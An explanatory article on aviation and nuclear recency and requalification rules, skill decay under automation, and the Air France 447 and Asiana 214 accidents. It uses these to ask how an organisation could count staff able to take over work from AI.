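# Recency and requalification rules for manual skills in aviation and nuclear operations, and their use as a model for counting staff who could take over from AI

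## What is the difference between being licensed, current and proficient?

Recency and requalification rules are laws that require people in safety-critical jobs to keep showing that they can still do the work for which they once qualified. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for airline pilots, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes those for nuclear reactor operators, who are licensed to manipulate a reactor's controls. A pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days, and a reactor operator must have worked a minimum number of shifts in the calendar quarter. Both also return regularly for training and tests, much of it in a simulator that reproduces a particular aircraft type or plant closely enough for the training or test to count.

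In both aviation and nuclear operations, machines do most of the routine control. The rules are therefore relevant to other employers who hand work to AI and need to know whether the people who used to do a task, or who now only supervise it, could take it back.

### Four conditions that can come apart

Initial qualification means that a person once learned a task and passed an exam in it. Recency, which pilots usually call currency, means that the person has performed the task often enough within some recent period. Proficiency is the ability to perform the task to a set standard now, and establishing it takes a test or an observed performance. Authorisation is permission to do the task today. The word "licensed" is ambiguous because people use it both for someone who once qualified and for someone who may start work today.

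A long-haul relief pilot, who takes over in the cruise while colleagues rest, might have trained on the Boeing 777 years ago and passed every check since, but seldom land the aircraft. Once she has made fewer than three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, she loses her recency and with it her authorisation to serve as a required member of the crew, even though her skill is almost the same as it was the day before. In *Comparing Currency*, Weigel, a working 737 pilot, writes that international relief pilots routinely restore their landing currency in the simulator, and that many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic.

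To regain her recency, she must satisfy a check pilot, who examines other pilots for the airline. eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires the check pilot to watch three takeoffs and landings and then certify that she is "proficient and qualified". The check pilot may demand further manoeuvres before signing. Counting landings and judging skill are therefore separate steps in the regulation. A pilot whose recency never lapses does not face this judgement, so the evidence of her proficiency has to come from the other checks that airline pilots must pass.

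The same pilot could have plenty of landings, all in fair weather, with the autopilot flying until the last few minutes and automatic thrust on until the end. She would be current and authorised, but you could not tell from her landing count whether she could hand-fly a whole approach with automatic thrust off. AIN's *Developing Personal Proficiency Plan* (2022), from an aviation trade publisher, says that a pilot can easily be current without being proficient, though a proficient pilot is likely to be current. The FAA's guidance for private pilots, *AC 61-98E* (2024), lists pilots who are "instrument rated, but not instrument proficient" among those at risk of losing control in cloud. These pilots once qualified to fly by instruments alone but can no longer do it well. Some corporate flight departments therefore record proficiency separately. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association,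 describes departments that rate each pilot's proficiency as part of a flight's risk assessment and use the ratings to choose crew pairings for riskier airports.

A reactor operator can be current and proficient but unlicensed, because his licence is tied to a plant. Under the conditions in eCFR's *Licenses*, it covers only the named facility and expires after six years or as soon as he stops working for the plant's owner. If he resigns on Friday to join another plant of the same design, then on Monday he is not licensed to operate any reactor, even though he has worked recent shifts, just passed his annual operating test and knows the controls thoroughly. He can also be licensed and proficient but not current. If he stays at his plant but spends two quarters in the training department, he can keep up his requalification, the repeating cycle of training and examination, and pass his tests.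 His licence remains valid but becomes inactive because he has not worked the required shifts, and he needs supervised time in the control room before he can resume his duties.

An operator can also have recency without much practice. The eCFR defines him as "actively performing" his functions when he holds a shift position that requires a licence and carries out its duties. A quarter of steady running at full power, when much of the work is watching, satisfies this as well as a quarter of start-ups and equipment failures.

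Other people meet little more than one of the four conditions. A captain who retired ten years ago has only initial qualification. A trainee who handles every simulated fault correctly in the week before the licence arrives is proficient but not yet authorised. The law requires both initial qualification and recency for authorisation, but it cannot reliably ensure that authorised people are still proficient, because skill can decline between tests.

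### What the machines do and what the crew still does

A basic autopilot, as described in FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, controls an aircraft's pitch (nose up or down) and roll (bank left or right). The crew can set it to hold a heading and an altitude, or couple it to the navigation system so that it follows a programmed course and can fly an approach towards the runway. Hirschman (2022), in *Autopilot*, compares the original idea to cruise control in a car and notes that airliner crews often turn the autopilot on shortly after takeoff and turn it off on final approach.

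Automatic thrust, also called autothrottle, controls engine power, most often to hold a speed that the crew or the flight computer has selected. In a descent it may instead reduce the engines to idle, and the aircraft then holds its speed by raising or lowering its nose. A third aid, the flight director, shows the pilot on a display which pitch and bank to fly, but does not move the controls.

Because a crew can switch these aids on and off separately, "flying by hand" covers several different tasks. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines, defines manual flight as physically controlling pitch, roll, yaw "and/or thrust". Under that definition, a pilot who steers while automatic thrust controls the speed is flying manually, but gets much less practice than a pilot who has everything switched off and must judge speed, height and course together. According to the FAA,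 pilots on average control the aircraft manually for only a small portion of flight time, usually takeoff and landing. The rest of the time they choose and program the automatic modes, check that the aircraft is doing what they intended, talk to air traffic control and deal with whatever the automation cannot. The guidance is advisory, but one of its guiding principles is that each pilot is responsible for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft", so no pilot should specialise only in monitoring.

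A reactor has two automatic systems. The control system makes routine adjustments, for example by inserting or withdrawing control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The protection system monitors measurements such as coolant flow, temperature and level, and trips the reactor, or shuts it down rapidly, when they pass set limits. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, automatic and manual trips both insert the control rods fully into the core within a handful of seconds. The protection system uses several sensors and channels for each signal so that one faulty sensor does not shut down a healthy plant. According to NRC guidance, it can also pass information to the equipment that starts emergency safety features, while the instruments give operators the information they need to monitor the plant and decide on manual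 control. Operators still start the reactor up, shut it down in an orderly way, make some power changes by hand and work out what has gone wrong when an alarm sounds.

Reactor operators often have time to do so. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Operating procedures and man-machine interface*, from a French engineering reference work, describes an approach in which the protection system takes corrective action on its own for at least thirty minutes while the operators diagnose the state of the plant. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects on approach has only seconds. Machinery can also bring a reactor to a safe condition without human help, although the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft in the air has no equivalent condition, so a person or an automatic system must keep flying it.

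### Why automation wears away the skill that a takeover needs

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, and its rate varies with the task and the person. Time away from the job is the obvious cause, and AIN lists illness, military leave, long holidays and the pandemic among the reasons pilots stop flying. But someone can also lose a skill while working every day if a machine performs the task and the person only watches.

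The classic argument on this point comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute with the same title, recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, many managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove human error by removing the operators. Bainbridge replied that designers who try this still leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, plus two further duties: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

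Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator then cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness.

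Knowledge fades too. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

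People are also poorly suited to monitoring automation. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If the computer also makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check those decisions in real time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though she warned that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

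The paper argues from other people's experiments and gives no figure for how fast operators lose their skill or how much practice would preserve it. Parts of it have direct support. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected system failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Industry bodies have also accepted much of the reasoning. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, predicted that the operator would become a "situation manager" who handles the unexpected. It advised designers to make systems fail gradually, so that operators need not suddenly take control in areas where they have had little practice. Plants and airlines therefore shouldn't assume that the human backup stays as good as it was when the automation was introduced, even though automation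 may well prevent more accidents than lost skill causes.

### Counting the people who could take over

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents that do white-collar work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. Pilots and reactor operators have worked this way for decades, under rules that produce a dated record of who has done what. Could an organisation that hands work to AI use similar rules to find out how many of its people can still do that work?

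Whether an organisation has enough staff to take over from an AI depends on what it counts. In a hypothetical example, a lender lets an AI system decide loan applications. Its personnel files list forty employees who trained as loan officers. Twelve of them have decided a case unaided in the past three months. Seven of those twelve would meet the old standard if tested this week, and five of the seven still have the system access and signing authority to approve a loan. The lender would need twenty people to run the department without the AI. It has twice that many trained employees, but only five who are able and permitted to start tomorrow.

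That number matters to anyone who wants to be able to switch the AI off, because the decision depends on whether staff can take over its work. With twenty capable people, the lender can stop the system on suspicion alone and spend a month investigating before deciding whether to restart it. With five, stopping the system creates an emergency of its own, so managers have a strong reason to leave it running until the evidence against it is overwhelming, even though the off switch works just as well.

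The number of staff who could take over matters less where the work can wait. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer where shutting down is simple and cheap, and a firm whose AI drafts advertising copy can stop for a week at little cost. Payroll, hospital scheduling and electricity dispatch are closer to flying an aircraft, because they can't easily stop.

The count can also fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of the early 1980s were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation that has just introduced AI is in the same position, because the people monitoring it used to do the job and can still catch errors and step in. As they forget their skills, move on and retire, their replacements will have learned the work by watching a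 machine do it. The daily output will not reveal this loss of skill as long as the machine performs well.

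## What must an airline pilot do to stay qualified, and how much of it by hand?

A US airline pilot stays qualified by making three takeoffs and landings every 90 days and by returning to a simulator, usually once or twice a year, for training and tests. Very little of this has to be hand-flown. The landing rule does not mention hand-flying, and the standard test expressly requires the pilot to hand-fly only one approach. The longest list of manual exercises is in a course on stalls and loss of control that pilots repeat every two years.

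The rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Part 121 governs airlines, Part 135 governs commuter and charter flights, and Part 61 governs pilots' certificates in general.

### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, an airline may not use a pilot as a required crew member, and she may not serve as one, unless she has made the three takeoffs and landings. She must make them in the type of aircraft she will fly, so landings in a 737 do not keep her current on a 777. The FAA can relax the same-type requirement for related aircraft if the airline shows that safety will not suffer. Weigel points out that the airline rule, unlike the one for private pilots, has no separate requirement for night flying.

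The 90-day window moves forward every day, so a pilot's lapse date depends on her third most recent takeoff and landing. Suppose she makes one of each on days 5, 30, 55 and 80 and then goes on leave. She stays current through day 120. On day 121 the takeoff and landing from day 30 drop out of the window, leaving only two of each, and she lapses. An airline can therefore work out each pilot's lapse date in advance from the dates of her recent takeoffs and landings.

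She may make all three takeoffs and landings in a simulator of Level B or higher, on a scale from A to D. A qualified person must occupy each required crew seat, and the crew must operate the simulator as they would an aircraft in normal flight. They may not use its repositioning feature, which puts the aircraft straight back on the approach, so she cannot log three quick landings from a mile out. But § 121.439 sets no limit on how many consecutive 90-day periods she may cover this way.

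If she lapses, she must make three more takeoffs and landings, in the aircraft or the simulator, under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include:

- a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, the one whose loss does most harm to the aircraft's handling or performance;
- a landing from an instrument landing system (ILS) approach, in which radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway, flown to the lowest minimum that the airline may use;
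- a landing to a full stop.

The check pilot then signs the statement of proficiency described earlier. A lapsed pilot therefore has to handle an engine failure and fly an approach in simulated low visibility, while a pilot who made three easy landings in time does not have to do either.

According to the FAA's *Legal Interpretation* (2014), a pilot who relieves the first officer during the cruise needs all the usual qualifications of a first officer except landing recency. A first officer without landing recency may also relieve the captain during the cruise. The 777 relief pilot whose recency has lapsed can therefore still do her cruise duty. Under this interpretation, pilots with no recent landings could occupy both seats for some hours while the captain and first officer rest. In effect, the FAA has tied recency to the part of the flight in which a pilot needs the skill.

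### Does an automatic landing count?

The rule for pilots in general, eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, also requires three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, but the pilot must have "acted as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". The charter and commuter rule, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, uses almost the same phrase. Both apply only to the pilot in command. Section 121.439 covers first officers as well as captains, but it requires only that the pilot "has made" the takeoffs and landings. Captains who comply with it are exempt from the stricter § 61.57 on the airline's own flights.

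FAA lawyers have interpreted "sole manipulator" in two letters. In 2012, John Collins asked whether a flight instructor could count landings that a student had flown. The FAA said no, because the phrase excludes any landing in which someone else was the sole manipulator.

In the FAA's *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51*, the agency's lawyers told Daniel Murphy that a pilot could log time as sole manipulator with the autopilot engaged. They considered managing an autopilot "the equivalent of manipulating the controls", much like managing trim, which relieves the pilot of steady pressure on the controls. Read together, the letters allow a pilot to log time while managing an autopilot, but not while another person is flying.

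The Murphy letter concerns logbooks, however, and neither letter deals with automatic landings. No FAA interpretation appears to settle whether automatic landings count towards the 90-day total. The argument for counting them is that § 61.57 and § 135.247 are worded almost identically to the logbook rule, so the same reasoning should apply. The argument against is that a rule about logging hours has a different purpose, and that a landing count has little point unless it records practice at landing.

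The case for counting automatic landings is stronger under § 121.439, because it omits the phrase about manipulating the controls. The procedure for restoring recency also supports counting them, because one of its three required landings must follow an approach to the lowest minimum. At an airline approved to land in dense fog, crews commonly fly such an approach on autopilot, often all the way to touchdown, so that landing could be automatic. An airline can set a stricter standard in its own manual, but the federal rule does not require it to record how a pilot made each landing.

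### The six-month instrument rule

Section 61.57 has a separate recency rule for flying by instruments, in cloud or poor visibility. In the six calendar months before the month of the flight, the pilot must have performed and logged six instrument approaches, holding procedures (flying a set pattern while waiting), and intercepting and tracking courses with electronic navigation. She can do this in real cloud, with a device that blocks her view outside, or in a suitable simulator or training device.

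A pilot who completes every required item in January may fly on instruments until the end of July. From August she may not, but she has six months, until the end of the following January, to restore her currency by practising the missing items. After that she must pass an instrument proficiency check with an examiner, an authorised instructor or another approved person.

A pilot may also be able to meet the six-month rule without hand-flying any of the six approaches. Jared Allen, a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, argues in AOPA's *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged* that the Murphy letter's reasoning would probably let a pilot count approaches flown on autopilot, though he suggests flying a few practice approaches by hand. Airline captains who comply with Part 121's own requirements are also exempt from this rule, so the evidence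 that they can fly on instruments comes mainly from simulator checks.

### Recurrent training and proficiency checks

The federal rules, as reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, require every airline pilot to have completed recurrent ground and flight training in the past 12 calendar months, and captains to have completed further flight training in the past six. Under § 121.441, a captain must also have passed a proficiency check on the aircraft type in the past 12 months, and either another check or an approved simulator course in the past six.

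The rule is looser for first officers. They need a check or a line-oriented course, which simulates a complete airline flight, within 24 months. They also need a check or any approved simulator course within 12 months. As the rule is worded, a first officer could meet both limits through courses alone, although an airline may insist on a check. Captains also take a yearly line check, in which a check pilot observes an ordinary flight. The line check does not prescribe any hand flying.

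CustomsMobile's *Appendix F to Part 121* lists what a proficiency check must contain. The only item with the words "manually controlled" is an ILS approach with a simulated failure of one engine. The failure should occur before the aircraft starts along the final approach course and must last until touchdown or through a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Captains and first officers both fly this item, and the check pilot cannot waive it.

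The pilot may have some automatic help even on this approach. FAA's *Pilot Training and Checking* (2016), which is advisory, lets her follow the flight director. It does not require her to switch off automatic thrust for this item, so whether she must do so depends on the aircraft and the airline's procedures. The tolerances are tight on the final approach, where neither the course needle nor the glide path needle may move more than a quarter of its scale.

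In practice, pilots fly several other parts of the check by hand, although Appendix F does not describe them as manual. These include a takeoff in which an engine fails just after the aircraft has become too fast to stop safely, a landing with half the engines out, and steep turns at 45 degrees of bank. The check pilot may waive the steep turns and two of the three recoveries from an approaching stall. Under the guidance, pilots may fly non-precision approaches, which lack the glide path beam of an ILS, either by hand or with the automation. The check can also include correct use of the autopilot.

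The FAA tells check pilots to consider waiving items for a pilot who performs at a high level, and to waive nothing for one who only just meets the standard. If a pilot fails an item, the check pilot may suspend the check, give extra training and then test the item again. A pilot who still cannot perform satisfactorily may not fly for the airline until she passes a new check. The airline's records must show the initial failure, the training and the result of the second attempt, so they contain more information about skill than a landing count does.

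Even after passing a check, a first officer with fewer than 100 hours in that role on the type must leave takeoffs and landings to the captain in certain conditions, such as low visibility, a wet runway or a crosswind above 15 knots, unless the captain is a qualified check pilot. The rule protects passengers from inexperience, but it also gives practice in difficult landings to the captain, who needs it less.

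### Stall and upset training

The clearest hand-flying requirements are in eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, which covers "extended envelope" training. In a simulator of Level C or higher, pilots train in conditions at or beyond the edge of normal flight. They must fly three exercises by hand: slow flight, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and an instrument departure and arrival. They also practise recovering from upsets (extreme pitch or bank), a full stall and a bounced landing. They repeat the bounced-landing recovery every 36 calendar months and all the other exercises every 24.

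In its guidance, the FAA tells pilots to follow the departure and arrival routes, and the climb or descent profile, without the autopilot or automatic thrust. The pilot then has to control steering, height and speed manually, and the FAA warns of "significant workload challenges". After a loss of reliable airspeed, the pilot has to fly by setting known combinations of pitch and engine power.

The FAA included these exercises because it considered manual handling essential to preventing stalls and upsets, according to the rulemaking text quoted in *GA Extended Envelope Training Required for Airlines* (2019) by SAFE, a US association of flight instructors. An airline cannot substitute a proficiency check for them. But they are instructor-guided training, and two years is a long interval for a skill the pilot may hardly use in between. Pilots could practice more on ordinary flights, but the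 FAA only encourages hand-flying there and does not require it.

### Airlines that design their own programme

An airline can replace much of this standard scheme with an Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a training and testing programme that it designs and the FAA approves. According to the FAA's 2014 memo, the airline must write a Qualification Standards Document that lists the federal requirements its curriculum will replace. Any requirement that the approved curriculum does not specifically address still applies.

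How much an AQP pilot must fly by hand therefore depends on the airline's document. If the document replaces the standard check, the engine-out approach in Appendix F is no longer automatically the minimum, and the programme may require more manual flying or arrange it differently. Two pilots who fly the same type for different airlines can both be qualified after passing different tests. To compare them, you would need to know what each airline tested as well as when each pilot passed.

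### How European rules differ

The European Union's recency rule is FCL.060, in the consolidated aircrew regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026). According to the text quoted in *90 days recent experience*, a post on a pilots' forum (Bobermo, 2020), a captain or co-pilot must have carried out three takeoffs, approaches and landings in the preceding 90 days, in the aircraft or a full flight simulator. Unlike the American rule, it lists approaches, but neither rule includes the phrase "sole manipulator".

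Pilots have argued about whether a landing counts for the crew member who was only monitoring. In the forum thread *FCL.060 90 days restriction*, one contributor reports that the UK regulator and most of the airline manuals they had seen credit only the pilot who handled the controls. The contributor also quotes the international standard, which requires the pilot to have "operated the flight controls" during three takeoffs and landings. This is informal evidence of practice, and it does not settle whether an automatic landing counts.

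The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a separate role for relief pilots, the cruise relief co-pilot (*FCL.001 Competent authority*). These pilots have their own recency requirement, whereas the FAA exempts relief pilots from landing recency. When EASA proposed changes to this requirement, one respondent objected that training organisations had no capacity to check and train relief pilots every 90 days. EASA accepted the comment and offered more ways to stay recent (*CRD 2014-25*). A later amendment revised the provisions again to ensure adequate training and proper procedures for transferring authority between pilots in flight (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). National authorities can also grant exemptions from the 90-day rule, as they did during the pandemic under EASA's *Guidelines for handling exemptions to flight crew recency requirements* (2020).

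European airline pilots take an operator proficiency check on normal, abnormal and emergency procedures, which is usually valid for six months. A yearly licence check renews the right to fly the aircraft type and includes an approach flown by hand with a simulated failure of one engine. Check forms can record manual and automatic flying separately. A Malaysian form, CAAM's *Application Report Form REV 1 Multi crew Operations Aeroplane Pilot Proficiency Check* (2021), has separate entries for an approach flown manually with the flight director, one flown with the autopilot, and one flown manually with an engine out.

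European airlines may instead adopt evidence-based training, which replaces the repeated list of manoeuvres with simulator sessions built around problems that crews meet in service. Instructors grade each pilot on a set of competencies, with separate grades for controlling the flight path by hand and through automation. A pilot who manages the automation well but flies poorly by hand should therefore get a good grade for automation and a low one for manual flying, whereas a single pass mark could hide the difference.

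### A long-haul pilot's 90 days

How much hand-flying can lie behind a valid landing count? Take a US pilot who flies long-haul in four-pilot crews, under these assumptions:

- She makes eight return trips in 90 days, at 14 hours each way. That is 16 flights and 224 flight hours.
- Two pilots are at the controls at any time and the four share the work equally, so she spends 112 hours there.
- The four also share takeoffs and landings equally, which gives her four of each.
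- She hand-flies for two minutes after each takeoff and two minutes before each landing, with automatic thrust on throughout.

The assumption about takeoffs is realistic because the FAA sets minimum heights for using the autopilot, which it revised in *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014). Planning partly determines which pilot lands. A letter reproduced in the FAA's *Remsen 2016 legal interpretation* (2016) cites the rule that the pilot who flies the landing must have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty period.

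On these figures, she hand-flies for 16 minutes in 90 days, about 0.1% of her flight hours and 0.2% of her time at the controls. She never controls the engine power herself. She is still current, and has made one more landing than the rule requires.

The table compares her with three colleagues who work the same 224 hours. The second pilot lets the aircraft land itself every time. The third hand-flies eight minutes of each departure and 12 minutes of each arrival, with automatic thrust off only for arrivals. The fourth does mostly relief duty and gets only two takeoffs and two landings.

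| Pilot | Takeoffs and landings | Minutes hand-flown | Minutes with automatic thrust also off | Current under § 121.439? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual use of autopilot | 4 of each | 16 | 0 | Yes |
| All landings automatic | 4 of each | 8 | 0 | Probably |
| Extra hand-flying | 4 of each | 80 | 48 | Yes |
| Mostly relief duty | 2 of each | 8 | 0 | No |

The relief pilot does not meet the rule because she has had too few chances to land. She has hand-flown for as long as the colleague whose landings were all automatic, yet she has to requalify with a check pilot while he probably remains current. Her simulator session will include an engine failure and a low-visibility approach, so the airline will then have better recent evidence about her than about him. The rule also gives the same result for the pilots with 16 and 80 minutes of hand-flying, although the pilot with 80 minutes is the only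 one of the four who has controlled the engine power by hand.

The count also doesn't show when in the period the pilot practiced. If she makes three landings in the first ten days and then does only relief duty, she is still current on day 90, about 80 days after she last landed. A proficiency check would add at least one approach flown by hand with an engine out, but checks take place every six or twelve months, so they often fall outside the 90 days.

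A short-haul pilot with similar hours gets far more practice. If he flies 120 flights of 1.75 hours each and splits the takeoffs and landings equally with one colleague, he makes 60 of each in 210 flight hours. At the same four minutes for each flight he handles himself, he flies by hand for 240 minutes, 15 times the first long-haul pilot's total, although both count as current under § 121.439.

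## Why do regulators urge pilots to fly by hand, and has it worked?

Regulators urge airline pilots to fly by hand because accident investigations and data from ordinary flights suggested that crews were handling sound aircraft badly after the automation disconnected. The FAA and EASA have both published advice on hand-flying since 2013, but airlines do not have to follow it. There appear to be no public figures on whether pilots hand-fly more than they used to.

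The argument centers on two accidents in which the engines and flight controls worked, but the crew let the aircraft become too slow to stay in the air.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), draws on the flight recorders, which searchers took 23 months to recover.

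The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight controls switched to a backup mode in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

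The copilot who took the controls had only to keep the wings level in light turbulence, with an unfamiliar roll response, and leave the nose roughly where it was. The back-up mode would have kept the aircraft nearly level in pitch without his help. Instead he moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop in roll and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed quickly. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not far enough.

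The airspeed on the left-hand display was at first wrong for only 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot selected maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

A count of recent landings would not have identified this crew as out of practice. In the previous three months, the captain had made eight landings, the copilot at the controls seven, and the other copilot six. The other copilot had flown the outbound leg to Rio himself to keep his A330 and A340 rating current. All three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in the simulator during the latest training season, and the copilot at the controls had done so only four months earlier.

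Unlike the accident, that practice took place at low altitude, and the simulated fault did not set off the stream of messages that appeared over the Atlantic. The copilots had met stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. The margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller at cruising height, and neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand there. The BEA listed this lack of training among the factors that explained the accident. It recommended that EASA require regular exercises in recognising and recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

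### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The pilot flying was a trainee captain on the 777. The captain supervising him was experienced on the 777 but on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The weather was clear, and the crew were making a visual approach, judging the descent largely by eye. According to NTSB staff slides, it was the trainee's first visual approach outside the simulator without a glide path beam to follow, and he found it stressful.

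Air traffic control asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by then the aircraft was well above the normal path. The trainee selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster, but this mode began a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic thrust into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed, and none of the three pilots noticed.

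At 500 feet the speed was correct, at 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by that point, so the crew should have climbed away and tried again, but they continued the approach. At about 200 feet they realised they were low and slow, but they did not start to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb in time.

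The trainee was therefore controlling pitch and roll by hand, while the automatic thrust was switched on but was not controlling the speed. He needed to notice the falling airspeed and push the thrust levers forward. The NTSB concluded that if he had hand-flown the 777 more during training, he would most likely have noticed the speed decaying and added power. It criticised Asiana's policy, which emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage hand-flying on passenger flights. An investigator at the NTSB's hearing, quoted in Digital Journal, described pilots using the autopilot down to as low as 1,000 feet. At a normal rate of descent, a pilot who does this hand-flies for less than a minute and a half before each landing.

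In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to Asiana's chief executive, the NTSB asked the airline to provide for more manual flight, both in training and on ordinary flights. This was one of 27 recommendations from the investigation.

### Did the pilots lose a skill?

The Air France copilots had never learned the skill the emergency required, so they could hardly have lost it. The BEA wrote of "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". The Asiana trainee was new to the 777, and the NTSB argued that he had had too little practice flying it by hand, not that he had once flown it well and then declined. Neither investigation had a measurement of the pilots' earlier handling to compare with their handling on the day of the accident.

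An internal Air France safety review, cited by the BEA, gives some evidence of a wider weakness at the airline. It found that handling ability was sometimes poor among long-haul pilots and among pilots trained from scratch for the airline. The long-haul finding fits the idea that skills decay, because those pilots get few chances to practise. The pilots trained from scratch may just have had less handling experience to begin with.

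The investigators also named causes that practice in hand-flying would not have removed. On Air France 447, the crew received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. They saw only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, in rapid succession. The flight director's bars disappeared and then reappeared, at one point showing a nose-up command just as the aircraft approached the stall. Late in the descent, the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the data as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

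The BEA considered the copilots' surprise normal for any crew. It studied earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed in the cruise, and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. None appeared to have carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. That other crews also dismissed the warning suggests that the failure to recognise the stall had more to do with training and design than with two pilots' lost skill. But the earlier crews survived because they did not make the handling error that set this flight apart, which was to pull the aircraft into a steep climb.

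At San Francisco, confusion about the automation mattered at least as much as handling. The trainee misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic thrust worked together. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the automatic thrust would have switched to a speed-holding mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. A different switch position would therefore probably have prevented the loss of speed, even with the same handling skill.

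The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the crash to the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away. Contributing factors include fatigue, weak supervision, inadequate training in visual approaches, and complex automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training did not explain properly. Boeing rejected the criticism of its design, replying that the system had been used in more than 55 million safe landings, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*.

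More hand-flying might still have helped with some of this, because a pilot who regularly controls the thrust himself has more reason to watch the airspeed. But the benefit depends on what he practises. If the trainee had practised steering by hand while automatic thrust held the speed, he would still have relied on the automation for airspeed, which is the habit that failed him.

Lists of accidents blamed on poor hand-flying need the same scrutiny. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, includes a helicopter that hit a crane its pilot had not seen in time and an airliner that landed on the wrong runway. Those accidents were failures of lookout, planning or teamwork at least as much as of handling. A much clearer example of poor handling in the article is an Airbus A310 that struck its tail on a runway in the Azores in 2013 after the pilot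 recovered wrongly from a bounced landing.

### The working group and the auditors

Accidents are rare, and investigators study them because something went wrong, so regulators can't use them to judge how common weak handling is. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint government and industry panel, analysed a wider range of safety and operational data and produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to NBAA (2014), its 34 members drew on worldwide records of accidents, incidents and normal flights, and on interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

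The group found that weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills had led to more errors in manual handling. It also reported poor awareness of speed and altitude, and too much reliance on automation. It recommended that the FAA develop standards and guidance so that pilots would have chances to practise manual flight, be trained and checked in it, and work under policies suited to their aircraft type. These findings draw on normal flights, which makes them better evidence than a list of crashes. They show a pattern across the industry but do not isolate the cause, since more errors could come from lost skill, less thorough initial training or harder procedures.

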